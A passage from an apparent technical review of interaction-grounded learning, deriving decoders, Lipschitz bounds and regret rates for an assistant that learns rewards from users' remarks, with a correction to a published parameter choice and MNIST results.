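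$$\sigma=\frac12\left(\frac{\theta}{\alpha}-\frac1{K-\alpha}\right),\qquad \beta=\frac{\theta}{\alpha}-\sigma$$

The number $\sigma$ is half the gap between the highest posterior that any reply can have after a failure and the lowest that the best reply can have after a success. The ramp starts at $\beta$, the middle of this gap, and reaches 1 at $\theta/\alpha$:

$$G(v)=\begin{cases}0&\text{if } v<\beta\\(v-\beta)/\sigma&\text{if }\beta\le v<\beta+\sigma\\1&\text{if } v\ge\beta+\sigma\end{cases}$$

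In the running example, $\sigma=0.1225$ and the ramp rises from 0 at 0.493 to 1 at 0.615. If the best reply's estimated posterior after a success is 0.001 too low, the proxy falls from 1 to 0.992, and the reply's mean proxy falls from 0.8 to about 0.793.

With the exact posterior, the ramp has the same two properties as the step. After a failure, every posterior is at most $1/(K-\alpha)=\beta-\sigma$, which is below the start of the ramp, so the proxy is 0. After a success, the best reply's posterior is at least $\theta/\alpha$, where the ramp has reached 1. Other replies can now get partial credit after a success, but the proxy is never more than 1, so it still doesn't exceed the reward.

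A ramp across the whole gap, from 0.370 to 0.615, would also have both properties and would be half as steep. The paper's ramp leaves a buffer instead, so an estimate has to be wrong by more than $\sigma$ before a failure gets any credit.

### From posterior error to proxy error

For any two probabilities $u$ and $v$,

$$|G(u)-G(v)|\le\frac{|u-v|}{\sigma}$$

This holds because the ramp is the line $(v-\beta)/\sigma$ clipped to $[0,1]$. The line's values at $u$ and $v$ differ by exactly $|u-v|/\sigma$, and clipping can only bring them closer together. The Lipschitz constant is therefore $1/\sigma$, or about 8.2 in the example. The step has no Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small change in its input can change its output by 1.

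The inequality holds in each round, so it also holds on average:

$$\mathbb E\,\big|G(\hat h_a)-G(h^*_a)\big|\le\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E\,\big|\hat h_a-h^*_a\big|$$

This makes the regression guarantee useful even though it limits only the average error. If the average error in the posterior is 0.001 under uniform play, the average proxy error is at most 0.0082. Another policy may favour replies for which $\hat h$ is less accurate, but its average proxy error is at most $K=4$ times as large, or 0.033.

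The steepness of the ramp depends on how clearly success differs from failure. The last column of the table shows how much an error of 0.001 in the posterior can change the proxy.

| Problem | Highest posterior after failure, $1/(K-\alpha)$ | Lowest posterior of the best action after success, $\theta/\alpha$ | σ | Largest change in the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer out of ten | 0.111 | 1 | 0.444 | 0.002 |
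| One right answer out of four | 0.333 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.003 |
| Running example | 0.370 | 0.615 | 0.1225 | 0.008 |
| Running example with $\alpha=1.5$, $\theta=0.75$ | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Four right answers out of nine | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.040 |

In the fourth row, the designer is cautious and assumes less about the rewards. This makes the condition more likely to hold, but it also increases the Lipschitz constant, so the assistant needs a more accurate posterior to keep the proxies equally accurate. Zhang and colleagues note that the constant can grow like $s^2$, where $s$ is the number of right answers. It reaches 40 in the last row, where almost half of the answers are right.

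When the assistant passes proxies to an online regression oracle, the remaining error acts like misspecification, because the average label differs slightly from its intended value. The 2024 paper assumes that $F$ is well-specified, but its proof bounds the effect of the label error with the same inequality that Foster and Rakhlin use for misspecification. Unlike misspecification, this error shrinks as the assistant collects more uniform data for $\hat h$.

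In their 2026 paper on longer interactions, Zhang and colleagues need a second ramp. A conversation may reach a point where all final replies satisfy the user with the same known probability $c$. The posterior is then $1/K$ for each reply after any remark, and the decoder should return $c$. At every other point, some entry of the posterior differs from $1/K$ by at least

$$\kappa=\frac{K\theta-\alpha}{K(K-\alpha)}$$

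For the four replies, $\kappa$ is 0.176, the distance between the first reply's posterior after a failure (0.074) and the uniform value (0.25).

An abrupt switch between $c$ and the ramp would bring back the step's problem, since a small error could put the posterior on the wrong side of the switch. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between any entry of the posterior and $1/K$. The decoder returns $c$ when $\Delta$ is at most $\kappa/2$ and the ramp value $G$ when $\Delta$ is at least $\kappa$. In between, it returns the weighted average

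$$\frac{2(\kappa-\Delta)}{\kappa}\,c+\frac{2\Delta-\kappa}{\kappa}\,G$$

Its Lipschitz constant is at most $4/\kappa+1/\sigma$, or about 31 in the example. Distinguishing the two kinds of situation therefore nearly quadruples the sensitivity to errors in the posterior.

### Why regret in proxy rewards bounds true regret

Continuity keeps the learned proxies close to the exact ones, but the exact proxies can still be far from the true rewards. The surrogate reward function is the mean exact proxy for each context and action:

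$$\underline f(x,a)=\mathbb E_{y\mid x,a}\big[G(h^*_a(x,y))\big]$$

| Reply | True mean reward | Surrogate reward | True regret if sent | Surrogate regret if sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The surrogate understates the second reply by 0.3 and the last two by 0.1. No amount of data changes this, because these figures already use the exact posterior. Yet it never hides any regret. The two properties of the ramp, averaged over remarks, give $\underline f(x,a)\le f^*(x,a)$ for every action and $\underline f(x,a^*)=f^*(x,a^*)$ for the best action $a^*$. Therefore

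$$f^*(x,a^*)-f^*(x,a)\;\le\;\underline f(x,a^*)-\underline f(x,a)$$

Both sides have the same first term, and the right side subtracts no more than the left side. Summing over rounds shows that true regret never exceeds surrogate regret.

Bias did far more damage in the earlier example with follow-up questions. There, the proxy understated the value of the complete reply, which was the best one, and was exact for the partial reply, so the order reversed. With the ramp, the proxy is exact for the best reply and too low for its competitors, so the bias can only widen the best reply's lead. A general limit on the bias would have added as much as twice the largest bias per round, or 0.6 here, but bias in this direction adds nothing.

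The assistant has only the estimated posterior, so the full guarantee combines this inequality with the limit on proxy error. Write $V(\pi)$ for a policy's mean true reward and $\hat V(\pi)$ for its mean proxy computed from $\hat h$. Let $e$ be the average absolute error of $\hat h_a$ under uniform play. Then

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)\le\hat V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi)+\frac{2Ke}{\sigma}$$

The last term accounts for an error of at most $Ke/\sigma$ for each of the two policies. If the assistant could find exactly the policy with the highest $\hat V$, the difference $\hat V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi)$ would be at most zero. With $e=0.001$, that policy would lose at most 0.065 a round.

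The surrogate gives little information about how good the other replies are. If a content filter blocked the first reply, the best choice would be the second, which succeeds three times as often as the third, but the surrogate reward is 0 for all three remaining replies. The guarantee also depends on whether the policies being compared can choose the best action. If every policy in the class must avoid that action in some contexts, the policy with the highest surrogate reward may not have the highest true reward.

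### Would a step in the middle of the gap be enough?

The failure of a step at $\theta/\alpha$ does not show that every step fails. The following objection to the ramp and its analysis are our own, not from the papers.

The step can be moved down to $\beta$, the middle of the gap. In the example, $\beta$ is 0.493, close to the 0.5 that Maghakian and colleagues' rule would give. Every reply's posterior is then at least $\sigma$ below the step after a failure, and the best reply's posterior is at least $\sigma$ above it after a success. The decoder can therefore reward a failure, or miss a success of the best reply, only if the estimate is wrong by at least $\sigma$.

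By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean $e$ reaches $\sigma$ with probability at most $e/\sigma$. If the average posterior error is 0.01, these harmful mistakes happen in at most $0.01/0.1225$, or 8.2%, of rounds under uniform play. The ramp's average proxy error has the same upper bound, 0.082, so the step has an equally good guarantee even though it is not continuous.

This is enough for explore-then-exploit, in which the assistant first picks replies at random, then chooses the policy with the highest average proxy and uses it in all remaining rounds. The choice can go wrong only if the proxies are too high for the chosen policy or too low for the best one, and the step limits both errors. A reply that is good but not the best may get an unpredictable score after a success, but the true reward is then 1 and the score is either 0 or 1, so the score is never too high.

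The step can even do better than the ramp, because the regression guarantee also limits the posterior's mean squared error. If the root-mean-square error is 0.01, Chebyshev's inequality limits harmful mistakes to $(0.01/0.1225)^2$, or 0.7% of rounds. With the ramp, if the estimate is 0.01 too low after each success of the best reply, the proxy reward for each of those successes falls by 0.082. Both decoders still leave the sampling error from comparing policies on a finite number of rounds, so a more accurate decoder may not change how total regret grows with $T$.

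The conditions for using an online regression oracle are harder to satisfy, because SquareCB's proof requires $F$ to contain a function close to the mean label for every action, including actions that are good but not best. For the ramp, this function is the surrogate $\underline f$, and Zhang and colleagues also assume that $F$ contains it.

Suppose a question has five replies with mean rewards 0.45, 0.35, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. With $\alpha=1$ and $\theta=0.45$, the gap runs from 0.25 to 0.45, with its middle at 0.35. Because the mean rewards add up to 1, the second reply's posterior after a success is also 0.35, exactly on the step. The table shows the second reply's mean label for three estimates of that posterior, assuming that failures still get a label of 0.

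| Estimated posterior of the second reply after success | Mean label with the step at 0.35 | Mean label with the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.349 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.350 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.351 | 0.35 | 0.0035 |

Both 0 and 0.35 are safe values, because neither exceeds the true mean reward and the best reply still has 0.45. But if $\hat h$ is slightly too high for some questions and slightly too low for others, the mean label jumps between these values from question to question. The class $F$ may contain no function that matches these jumps, and making $\hat h$ more accurate might not remove them. The designer could enlarge $F$ to include every pattern of labels that the step might produce, but that would make the regression problem harder. With the ramp, $F$ only needs to contain one function that doesn't depend on the errors in $\hat h$.

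So a decoder that uses only the posterior of the assistant's reply needs continuity mainly to give the online oracle a stable target. Another decoder does not need continuity even for that. It compares the largest entry of the posterior with $\beta$, whichever reply the assistant sent. After a success, the largest entry is at least $\theta/\alpha$, because it is at least as large as the best reply's entry. After a failure, it is at most $1/(K-\alpha)$. In both cases, it is therefore at least $\sigma$ away from $\beta$.

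With the exact posterior, this decoder recovers the true reward for all replies. For example, when the second of the four replies satisfies the user, the largest entry is 0.615 and the proxy is 1. With an estimated posterior, the label can be wrong only if some entry is off by at least $\sigma$. When the decoder recovers the true reward, the oracle's target is $f^*$, which is in $F$ by realizability, so the extra assumption about the surrogate is unnecessary. However, the decoder needs the probabilities of all $K$ replies after each remark instead of just one.

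On this argument, Lipschitz continuity is one sufficient way to connect predicted rewards with true ones, but the gap $\sigma$ between success and failure is essential. The ramp and the alternatives all need $\sigma$ to be positive, and they become unreliable when $\sigma$ is small compared with the errors in $\hat h$.

### Lipschitz rewards are a different assumption

In bandit theory, "Lipschitz" more often describes the rewards themselves. In a Lipschitz bandit, similar contexts and actions have similar mean rewards:

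$$|f^*(x,a)-f^*(x',a')|\le L\cdot\text{distance}\big((x,a),(x',a')\big)$$

For example, the long technical reply from the first section satisfies a user of expertise $x$ with probability $0.2+2.4\,x(1-x)$, a curve whose slope is at most 2.4 in absolute value. Two users whose expertise differs by 0.01 therefore have satisfaction probabilities within 0.024 of each other. A learner that observes rewards can use this bound to predict one user's reward from the rewards of similar users.

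The ramp needs no such similarity because it is Lipschitz in the action posterior, so two almost identical questions may have entirely different best replies. The designer of a ramp calculates its Lipschitz constant, $1/\sigma$, from $\alpha$, $\theta$ and $K$, whereas $L$ in a Lipschitz bandit describes how quickly the true rewards vary.

Assuming smooth rewards also cannot replace the condition on $\alpha$ and $\theta$. If $f^*$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, then so is $1-f^*$. Swapping success and failure therefore preserves smoothness, and the assistant still could not tell whether they had been swapped.

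## What regret bound follows for indirect feedback?

Zhang and colleagues proved in a 2024 paper that an assistant that sees only remarks can achieve regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Both of their algorithms first send random replies to learn the action posterior, then use the ramp to turn later remarks into proxy rewards. One algorithm then commits to a single policy, while the other continues to learn with inverse-gap weighting.

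The exponent comes from choosing the number of random rounds, $N$, to minimize total regret. After these rounds, the error in the learned posterior is of order $1/\sqrt N$, and it adds to the assistant's regret in up to $T$ later rounds. Apart from constants, the total is $N+T/\sqrt N$, which is smallest when $N$ is of order $T^{2/3}$, and the total is then also of order $T^{2/3}$.

The bounds also depend on $K$, $\sigma$ and the size of $H$, the class of candidate posteriors. In the examples below, we pair each of a thousand reward functions with each of a thousand rules for reading remarks, so $|H|=1{,}000{,}000$. We write $\ell$ for $\log(|H|T)$, which is 27.6 for a million rounds, and set the unspecified constants in the new bounds to 1.

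### The posterior after N random rounds

After $N$ random rounds, the assistant keeps the candidate $\hat h$ that predicted its own replies with the smallest total squared error. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat h-h^*\|^2\le C\,\frac{\log(|H|/\delta)}{N}$$

for some constant $C$, where the average is over a new round with a random reply. The average distance is at most the square root of this, so it is of order $\sqrt{\log(|H|/\delta)/N}$.

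The squared distance shrinks like $1/N$, faster than the error in an average of $N$ noisy observations, which is usually of order $1/\sqrt N$. The rate is faster because similar candidates have similar errors in each round, which leaves little noise in the comparison between them.

To see this, take a wrong candidate $h$. Let $d$ be its distance from $h^*$ in one round, and let $Z$ be its squared error in that round minus the squared error of $h^*$. Given the context and the remark, $Z$ has mean $d^2$ and stays within a range of width $2\sqrt2\,d$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, then gives

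$$\mathbb E\big[e^{-Z/2}\big]\le e^{-d^2/4}$$

The rounds are independent, so these factors multiply. If $D$ is the candidate's mean squared distance from $h^*$, the chance that it fits all $N$ rounds at least as well as $h^*$ is at most $e^{-ND/6}$. The 6 replaces the 4 because $d$ varies from round to round. With 10,000 rounds and $D=0.01$, this chance is at most about 6 in 100 million. Even if $H$ contained a million such candidates, the chance that any of them fit at least as well as $h^*$ would be below 6%. Setting $|H|e^{-ND/6}=\delta$ and solving for $D$ gives the bound with $C=6$.

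Zhang and colleagues prove an inequality of the same kind and then apply a general theorem by Van Erven and colleagues (2015), which also covers many infinite classes. They treat the $K$ probabilities as one vector. Bounding each one separately would have worsened the result by a factor of $K$.

### Explore, then exploit

The simpler algorithm sends random replies for $2N$ rounds. It uses the first $N$ to fit $\hat h$ and the other $N$ to compare policies, then follows the policy with the best estimate for the rest of the run. The candidates are the greedy policies, one for each function in $F$, so they include the best policy $\pi^*$. The algorithm estimates the value of a policy $\pi$ by importance weighting:

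$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N}K\,\pi(a_i\mid x_i)\,G\big(\hat h_{a_i}(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest estimate. It can be worse than $\pi^*$ only if its estimate is too high or the estimate for $\pi^*$ is too low. Neither could happen with the exact posterior and unlimited data, because the ramp is never above a policy's true value and equals it for $\pi^*$. The two sources of error are therefore an inexact posterior and limited data.

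The estimate has two sources of error, sampling and the decoder $\hat h$. Each term in the sum lies between 0 and $K$, so the sampling error in the average over $N$ rounds is at most order $K\sqrt{\ell/N}$ for all policies at once. The ramp magnifies the error in $\hat h$ by up to $1/\sigma$ and the importance weight magnifies it by up to $K$, so it changes the estimate by at most order $(K/\sigma)\sqrt{\ell/N}$. The bound on the decoder's error is larger because $\sigma$ is always below 1/2. In the running example, $K/\sigma$ is about 33 and $K$ is 4.

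The chosen policy therefore loses at most order $(K/\sigma)\sqrt{\ell/N}$ a round. Exploration costs at most 1 a round, so

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le 2N+\frac{KT}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\ell}{N}}$$

up to constants. A longer exploration phase raises the first term and lowers the other. Setting $N$ equal to the last term gives

$$N=\left(\frac{KT}{\sigma}\right)^{2/3}\ell^{1/3}$$

and regret of the same order. This is the 2024 paper's theorem for explore-then-exploit. The table applies it to the running example, where $\sigma=0.1225$.

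| Rounds | Random rounds, 2N | Share of the run | Regret bound, 3N | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 618,000 | 62% | 926,000 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 66.5 million | 7% | 99.8 million | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 7.1 billion | 0.7% | 10.6 billion | 0.011 |

The bound isn't useful at a million rounds, since an assistant that sent random replies throughout would lose only 0.475 a round. With observed rewards and the same thousand functions, SquareCB's bound was 0.0105 a round after a million rounds. With indirect feedback, the assistant needs about a trillion rounds for a similar guarantee. The comparison is rough, because SquareCB's bound has explicit constants and this one doesn't.

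A smaller $\sigma$ requires more exploration. If exactly one of ten answers is right, 5% of a billion rounds are random. If four of nine are right, success and failure look much more alike, and the share rises to 33%. Cautious assumptions also increase exploration. In the running example, a designer who assumed only $\alpha=1.5$ and $\theta=0.75$ would have to explore for 12% of a billion rounds instead of 7%.

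### Inverse-gap weighting on proxy rewards

The other algorithm sends random replies for only $N$ rounds to fit $\hat h$. It then runs SquareCB, but gives the oracle the proxy $G(\hat h_{a_t}(x_t,y_t))$ instead of the reward.

The proof begins with the surrogate reward function $\underline f$, the mean proxy under the exact posterior. True regret never exceeds regret measured in $\underline f$, so it is enough to bound the latter. The per-round inequality for inverse-gap weighting holds for any rewards, including these. Summing it gives

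$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le N+\frac{2KT}{\gamma}+\frac\gamma4\,\mathbb E\left[\sum_t\big(\hat f_t-\underline f\big)^2\right]$$

with both functions taken at $(x_t,a_t)$. The remaining task is to show that the oracle's predictions stay close to $\underline f$.

The labels come from $\hat h$ and not from $h^*$, so their mean differs from $\underline f$ by a bias $b_t$. Comparing the oracle's squared error on the labels with that of $\underline f$ leaves a cross term, which the argument for misspecification bounds in terms of $b_t^2$:

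$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_t\big(\hat f_t-\underline f\big)^2\right]\le 2\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}+4\,\mathbb E\left[\sum_t b_t^2\right]$$

This step requires $F$ to contain $\underline f$. Otherwise the oracle's guarantee would not limit its error relative to $\underline f$.

The ramp is Lipschitz, so $b_t^2$ is at most $1/\sigma^2$ times the mean squared error of $\hat h_{a_t}$. But the regression bounds that error only for random replies, and the assistant no longer picks at random. This is where the proof needs coverage. Each reply made up a share $1/K$ of the training data, so

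$$\sum_{a=1}^K\mathbb E_{x,\,y\mid x,a}\big(\hat h_a-h_a^*\big)^2=K\,\mathbb E_{\text{random }a}\big(\hat h_a-h_a^*\big)^2\le\frac{K\ell}{N}$$

up to a constant. The sum covers every reply, so this limit holds whichever replies the assistant later prefers.

Unlike SquareCB's own guarantee, the argument also relies on independent contexts. Otherwise, an adversary could wait until the random rounds were over and then present only contexts on which $\hat h$ is wrong.

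Combining the pieces gives, up to constants,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le\gamma\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}+\frac{\gamma KT\ell}{\sigma^2N}+\frac{KT}{\gamma}+N$$

With the right $N$ and $\gamma$, this becomes the 2024 paper's other theorem:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=O\left(\sqrt{KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}}+\left(\frac{KT}{\sigma}\right)^{2/3}\ell^{1/3}\right)$$

The first term is the regret bound SquareCB would have if rewards were observed. For a thousand functions and a million rounds, it is about 7,400, while the term for learning the posterior is about 309,000. Continuing to learn after the random phase therefore doesn't improve the rate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but say the algorithm can still do better in practice.

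### A correction to γ

The theorem states the bound for a "certain choice of N and γ", and the proof gives both values at the end. The printed value of $\gamma$ doesn't produce the stated rate, so we derive $\gamma$ again from the last inequality in the proof.

For a given $\gamma$, the two terms that involve $N$ are equal when

$$N=\frac1\sigma\sqrt{KT\gamma\ell}$$

which agrees with the paper. Each of the two terms then equals this $N$, which grows with $\gamma$, while the exploration term $KT/\gamma$ falls. Setting $\sqrt{KT\gamma\ell}/\sigma=KT/\gamma$ and solving for $\gamma$ gives

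$$\gamma=\sigma^{2/3}(KT)^{1/3}\,\ell^{-1/3}$$

If $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}$ is large, $\gamma$ must also stay below $\sqrt{KT/\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}}$, its usual order in SquareCB, so the correct choice is the smaller of the two values.

The preprint has the same minimum, but with $\sigma^{-2/3}(KT)^{2/3}\ell^{-1/3}$ in place of the balanced value. The NeurIPS 2024 proceedings version of *Provably Efficient Interaction-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, still has the power $(KT)^{2/3}$.

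In the running example, the balanced value is about 13. The printed expression is about 33,800, so the minimum becomes $\sqrt{KT/\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}}$, or about 540. The formula for $N$ then gives about two million random rounds in a run of one million. More generally, when $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}$ doesn't grow with $T$, the printed choice makes both $N$ and the resulting bound grow like $T^{3/4}$. The theorem is still correct, because the proof works with the balanced value.

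With $\gamma = 13$, the assistant explores a lot. Even if the oracle predicted the surrogate rewards exactly (0.8 for the first reply and 0 for the others), the assistant would send one of the worse replies in about 21% of rounds. With $\gamma = 540$, it would do so in fewer than 1% of rounds, but the biased labels could add far more regret.

### Exploration reduces ε

Because the proof treats label bias like misspecification, there is a shorter route to the same rate, which is our own reading of the result. Misspecification adds regret of order $\varepsilon\sqrt K\,T$. The root-mean-square label bias is at most

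$$\varepsilon=\frac1\sigma\sqrt{\frac{K\ell}{N}}$$

Substituting this and adding the cost of the random rounds gives

$$N+\varepsilon\sqrt K\,T=N+\frac{KT}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac\ell N}$$

This is the same trade-off as in explore-then-exploit, so $N$ and the order of regret are the same. One factor of $\sqrt K$ comes from coverage, because a policy may favour the reply with the worst labels. The other comes from inverse-gap weighting, as it did for ordinary misspecification. The corrected $\gamma$ also fits, since $\sqrt K/\varepsilon$ is 13 when $\varepsilon=0.154$, the value for a million rounds.

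This $\varepsilon$ falls when the assistant explores for longer, unlike the misfit of a class, but halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many random rounds. The table shows the trade-off for a run of a billion rounds.

| Random rounds, N | Label bias, ε | Regret from the bias, ε√K·T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.096 | 192 million | 193 million |
| 10 million | 0.030 | 61 million | 71 million |
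| 33 million | 0.017 | 33 million | 67 million |
| 100 million | 0.010 | 19 million | 119 million |

The total changes little between 10 and 33 million random rounds, so the designer doesn't need to find the best $N$ exactly. Exploring too briefly is worse than it looks from the first column, because the bias then affects every later round.

This reading covers only the bias that comes from using $\hat h$ instead of $h^*$. If $F$ doesn't contain $\underline f$, or if the remarks violate the independence assumption, more random rounds won't remove the resulting error.

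### Conversations with several steps

So far, we have considered conversations in which the assistant sends one reply and the user responds with one remark. In a longer conversation, the assistant may ask a clarifying question or look something up before it answers, and the user reacts only at the end. Zhang and colleagues extended the method to this setting in a February 2026 paper.

In this model, a conversation has $m$ steps and moves among $S$ states. At each step the assistant picks one of $K$ actions, and the action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state. The assistant doesn't know these probabilities, but they are the same for all users. The reward depends on the context, the final state and the final action. Regret compares the assistant with the best policy for the whole conversation.

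The assistant needs a separate posterior for each final state, because the same remark may mean different things in different states. To learn one, it must visit that state many times and choose the last action at random. Some states are hard to reach, so the algorithm first trains a policy for reaching each one. It sets the reward to 1 for arriving there and 0 otherwise, which turns the task into ordinary reinforcement learning with an observed reward. After on the order of $1/\tau^2$ conversations, ignoring the dependence on $S$, $K$ and $m$, the policy reaches its target state with a probability within $\tau$ of the highest possible.

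The algorithm then drops every final state that its policy reaches in less than a fraction $4\tau$ of conversations. No policy can reach a dropped state with probability above $6\tau$, so ignoring all of these states adds at most order $S\tau$ to the regret per conversation. For each remaining state, the algorithm collects $N_0$ records with random final actions and fits a posterior.

The 2026 paper calls states where all actions are alike homogeneous, and its analysis requires the designer to supply their common success probability $c$. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is often reasonable because these states tend to be failures. For instance, if a conversation always ends in "I don't know", the designer can set $c=0$.

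The decoder for this setting is the blend of $c$ and the ramp from the previous section, which the paper calls $J$. Its Lipschitz constant is

$$L=\frac4\kappa+\frac1\xi$$

where $\xi$ is the paper's symbol for our $\sigma$. The second part is the slope of the ramp. The first comes from the region where $J$ mixes $c$ with the ramp, because a change in the posterior there also changes the weights on the two. Each weight changes at a rate of $2/\kappa$ and multiplies a number no larger than 1, so the proof adds the two rates. This is slightly wasteful, because the weights always sum to 1. When one rises, the other falls by the same amount, so $2/\kappa+1/\xi$ would be enough. For the four replies, that would lower $L$ from about 31 to about 20.

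In the last phase, the algorithm learns the policy. It passes the values of $J$ to a regression oracle and estimates the transition probabilities by counting. It then chooses how often to visit each state and take each action, to maximise predicted reward plus $1/\gamma$ times the sum of the logarithms of these frequencies. The logarithm becomes very negative when a frequency approaches zero, so the assistant keeps trying every action, as it does with inverse-gap weighting. Levy and colleagues designed this rule in 2023 for problems with observed rewards.

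### Why the rate becomes T^(3/4)

Each record now costs more than one conversation. A state that remains after the filter may be reachable in only about a share $3\tau$ of conversations, so $N_0$ records can take $N_0/(3\tau)$ conversations. Leaving out $S$, $K$, $m$ and logarithms, total regret is of order

$$\frac1{\tau^2}+\frac{N_0}{\tau}+\tau T+\frac{LT}{\sqrt{N_0}}$$

The terms are the costs of learning to reach the final states, collecting records, ignoring rare states and using biased labels. A smaller $\tau$ means that the algorithm ignores fewer conversations but has to work harder for each record. The two middle terms are equal at $\tau=\sqrt{N_0/T}$, where each is $\sqrt{N_0T}$. Setting this equal to the label term gives $N_0=L\sqrt T$, and regret is of order

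$$\sqrt L\,T^{3/4}$$

The first term is then only of order $\sqrt T/L$.

For a billion conversations and $L=31$, the algorithm would collect about a million records for each final state and set $\tau$ to about 0.03. Collecting one record could take up to 11 conversations, and the filter might drop a state that a good policy could reach in 19% of conversations. A larger $T$ allows a smaller $\tau$, but $\tau$ falls only as $T^{-1/4}$.

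The slower rate comes from final states that are hard to reach. Suppose the designer knew that, for each final state, some policy could reach it in more than 30% of conversations. The algorithm could then fix $\tau$ at 0.05 and drop no final states, and collecting a record would take at most about seven conversations, however long the run. The remaining trade-off would be between $N_0$ and $LT/\sqrt{N_0}$, and the rate would return to $T^{2/3}$.

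The 2026 theorem also states how regret depends on the number of states and actions. Its leading term has the factor $S^{1/2}K^{1/4}$, but the last inequality in the proof gives $S^{3/4}K^{1/2}$ when we balance it. The stated factor leaves out the exploration cost $mSKT/\gamma$, which is larger at the paper's own choice of $\gamma$. With the larger factor, the bound is

$$\tilde O\left(S^{3/4}K^{1/2}m^{1/4}\sqrt L\,T^{3/4}+\sqrt{SKmT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}}\right)$$

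apart from terms that grow more slowly with $T$. For ten states and four actions, the correction multiplies the leading term by about 2.5. It doesn't affect the power of $T$.

### Could regret grow more slowly than T^(2/3)?

Neither paper proves a lower bound, and the 2026 paper names the best possible rate as an open question.

Regret can't grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$ in general, because even an assistant that saw the rewards as well as the remarks would have regret of order $\sqrt T$ in the worst case. The condition on $\alpha$ and $\theta$ doesn't rule out the worst case. It allows, for example, two replies that each succeed about half the time and two that never succeed. The assistant then has to find out which of the first two is slightly better.

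The reason hard partial monitoring games have a lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$ doesn't apply here. In the spam filter with $c=0.6$, every label that helps separate two nearly equal guesses adds at least 0.1 to the regret. The assistant, by contrast, needs random replies only to learn what remarks mean. The posteriors after success and failure are at least $2\sigma$ apart for the best reply, and this gap doesn't shrink as $T$ grows. Once the assistant can read the remarks, it learns about the reward of every reply it sends.

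This makes a rate of $\sqrt T$ seem possible. The following argument, which is ours and appears in neither paper, supports it for single-step problems with finite classes. We replace the ramp with the decoder from the end of the previous section, which compares the posterior's largest entry with the middle of the gap. That decoder is wrong only if some entry of $\hat h$ is off by at least $\sigma$. Since the mean squared error of $\hat h$ is of order $\ell/N$, this happens in at most a fraction $\ell/(\sigma^2N)$ of rounds with random replies. Under any other policy, the fraction is at most $K$ times as large.

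After the random rounds, the assistant can run EXP4, an older bandit algorithm that keeps a weight for each policy in a finite class and updates the weights using importance-weighted rewards. Its regret against the best policy in the class is at most $\sqrt{2KT\log|F|}$ for any rewards between 0 and 1, including decoded ones. Wrong labels can raise the estimated value of the assistant's choices or lower that of $\pi^*$, so we count them twice:

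$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le N+\frac{2KT\ell}{\sigma^2N}+\sqrt{2KT\log|F|}$$

The best choice is $N=\sqrt{2KT\ell}/\sigma$, and the bound becomes

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le\frac{2\sqrt{2KT\ell}}{\sigma}+\sqrt{2KT\log|F|}$$

For a billion rounds of the running example, the regret bound is about 8.8 million, compared with 99.8 million for explore-then-exploit with the ramp. For a million rounds it is about 250,000, which is still lower than the regret from sending random replies throughout.

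The improvement comes from a bound on label errors that falls faster with $N$. With the ramp, the bound on the average label error is proportional to the error in the posterior, so it falls like $1/\sqrt N$. The other decoder is unaffected by errors smaller than $\sigma$, and the bound on its share of wrong labels falls like $1/N$. The trade-off changes from $N+T/\sqrt N$ to $N+T/N$, which is smallest when $N$ is of order $\sqrt T$.

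Replacing the decoder isn't enough if the assistant keeps SquareCB and its existing proof, because that proof depends on the root-mean-square bias. The few wrong labels might all fall on the same questions, where the bias could be close to 1. The root-mean-square bias could then still be of order $1/\sqrt N$, which gives the $T^{2/3}$ bound again. EXP4 avoids the problem because its bound needs no reward predictor. However, it has to store and update a weight for every policy, which is easy for a thousand policies but impossible for all the policies a neural network can represent.

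## How do the results hold up in experiments and when their assumptions fail?

In published experiments, algorithms that never observe a reward have come close to the best possible result. Most of these experiments simulate the feedback in ways that make the theory's main assumptions true, so they show that the method can work when those assumptions hold, but not how much regret a false assumption adds. No published bound covers this added regret for the ramp decoder. The second half of this section derives bounds for three of the assumptions and uses worked examples for a wrong $\alpha$ or $\theta$.

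### Images as feedback

Zhang and colleagues tested both of their 2024 algorithms on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In each of 60,000 rounds, the learner sees a digit and guesses its value. It then sees an image of the next digit up if the guess was right, or the next digit down if it was wrong. An image of a 4 means success if the context was a 3 and failure if it was a 5.

This design satisfies every assumption about the feedback. Given the context and the reward, the image does not depend on the guess, and the context and the image together determine the reward. One answer in ten is right, so $\alpha=\theta=1$. The only assumption the design does not guarantee is that small neural networks can represent the posterior and the rewards. The table gives averages over four runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

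| Algorithm | Decoder | Average reward during the run | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-exploit | Step | 0.614 (0.012) | 72.6% (1.5) |
| Explore-then-exploit | Ramp | 0.638 (0.042) | 75.9% (4.9) |
| Inverse-gap weighting | Step | 0.718 (0.006) | 89.4% (4.0) |
| Inverse-gap weighting | Ramp | 0.740 (0.022) | 90.3% (3.7) |

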